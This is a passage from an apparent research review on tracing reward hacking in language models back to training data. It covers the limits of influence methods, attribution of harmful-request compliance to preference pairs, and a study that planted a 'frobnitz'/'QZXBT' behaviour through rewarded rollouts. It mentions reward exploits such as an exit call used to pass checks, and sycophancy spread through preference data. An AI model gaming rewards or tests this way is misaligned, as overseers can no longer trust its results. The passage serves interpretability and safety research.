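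A low rank for documents about graders also doesn't show that the concept of a grader played no part. The model may have learned the concept so early and from so many texts that no single document has much influence by the end of training. It may have put the concept together from texts about exams, audits and referees that never mention AI. EK-FAC, as Grosse and colleagues applied it, also misses anything a document teaches through the attention layers. Contrasting cheating answers with honest ones can hide the concept too, because a model may need to understand what a test checks to pass it honestly. Documents that teach this would make both answers more likely, so their effect would cancel out in the contrast.

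### The search for a published trace

No published study appears to have traced a naturally learned reward exploit to particular documents. Xiao and Aranguri came closest, but they traced compliance with harmful requests, which is not a reward exploit, to preference pairs rather than pretraining documents. Nobody had planted the behaviour, and retraining confirmed that the pairs they identified contributed to it. They found it without knowing in advance what to look for, by comparing random user prompts with random preference pairs and grouping those that moved the model's internal activity in similar directions. One group contained harmful requests that the later model had started to answer, together with the pairs that rewarded such answers. Other groups revealed harmless changes, such as bold titles and longer replies to greetings.

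For reinforcement learning, Deng and colleagues attribute the spread of hacking to particular training problems instead of documents. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour, so that the right answer was known, and then looked for which of the model's own attempts had taught it. Planting also ensures that the behaviour has a concentrated cause, which a behaviour that arises naturally may not have. Blank and colleagues, whom Nautiyal cites, found that sycophancy was spread so widely through a preference dataset that filtering it out would have meant removing much of the data.

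Nautiyal fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ten examples in which it answered the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then gave extra reward to some early attempts that contained this answer. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the attempts with extra reward and retraining lowered the rate of the answer by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other attempts changed nothing. So the answer had a specific cause, but the attribution methods did not identify it reliably. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without any query, did better than the best attribution method in two of three runs. Scores for single attempts were also unstable. One method scored 0.62 (chance is 0.5) at separating attempts with the planted answer from those without it, but 0.53 on a new sample from the same model.

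One signal did appear in all three runs. The gradient of the planted answer's own tokens matched a query taken from the model's actual responses, but not one that Nautiyal constructed by putting the answer at the start of a reply. The exit call is also only a few tokens in a long program, so anyone tracing it through reinforcement learning should probably score those tokens separately and take the query from real transcripts.
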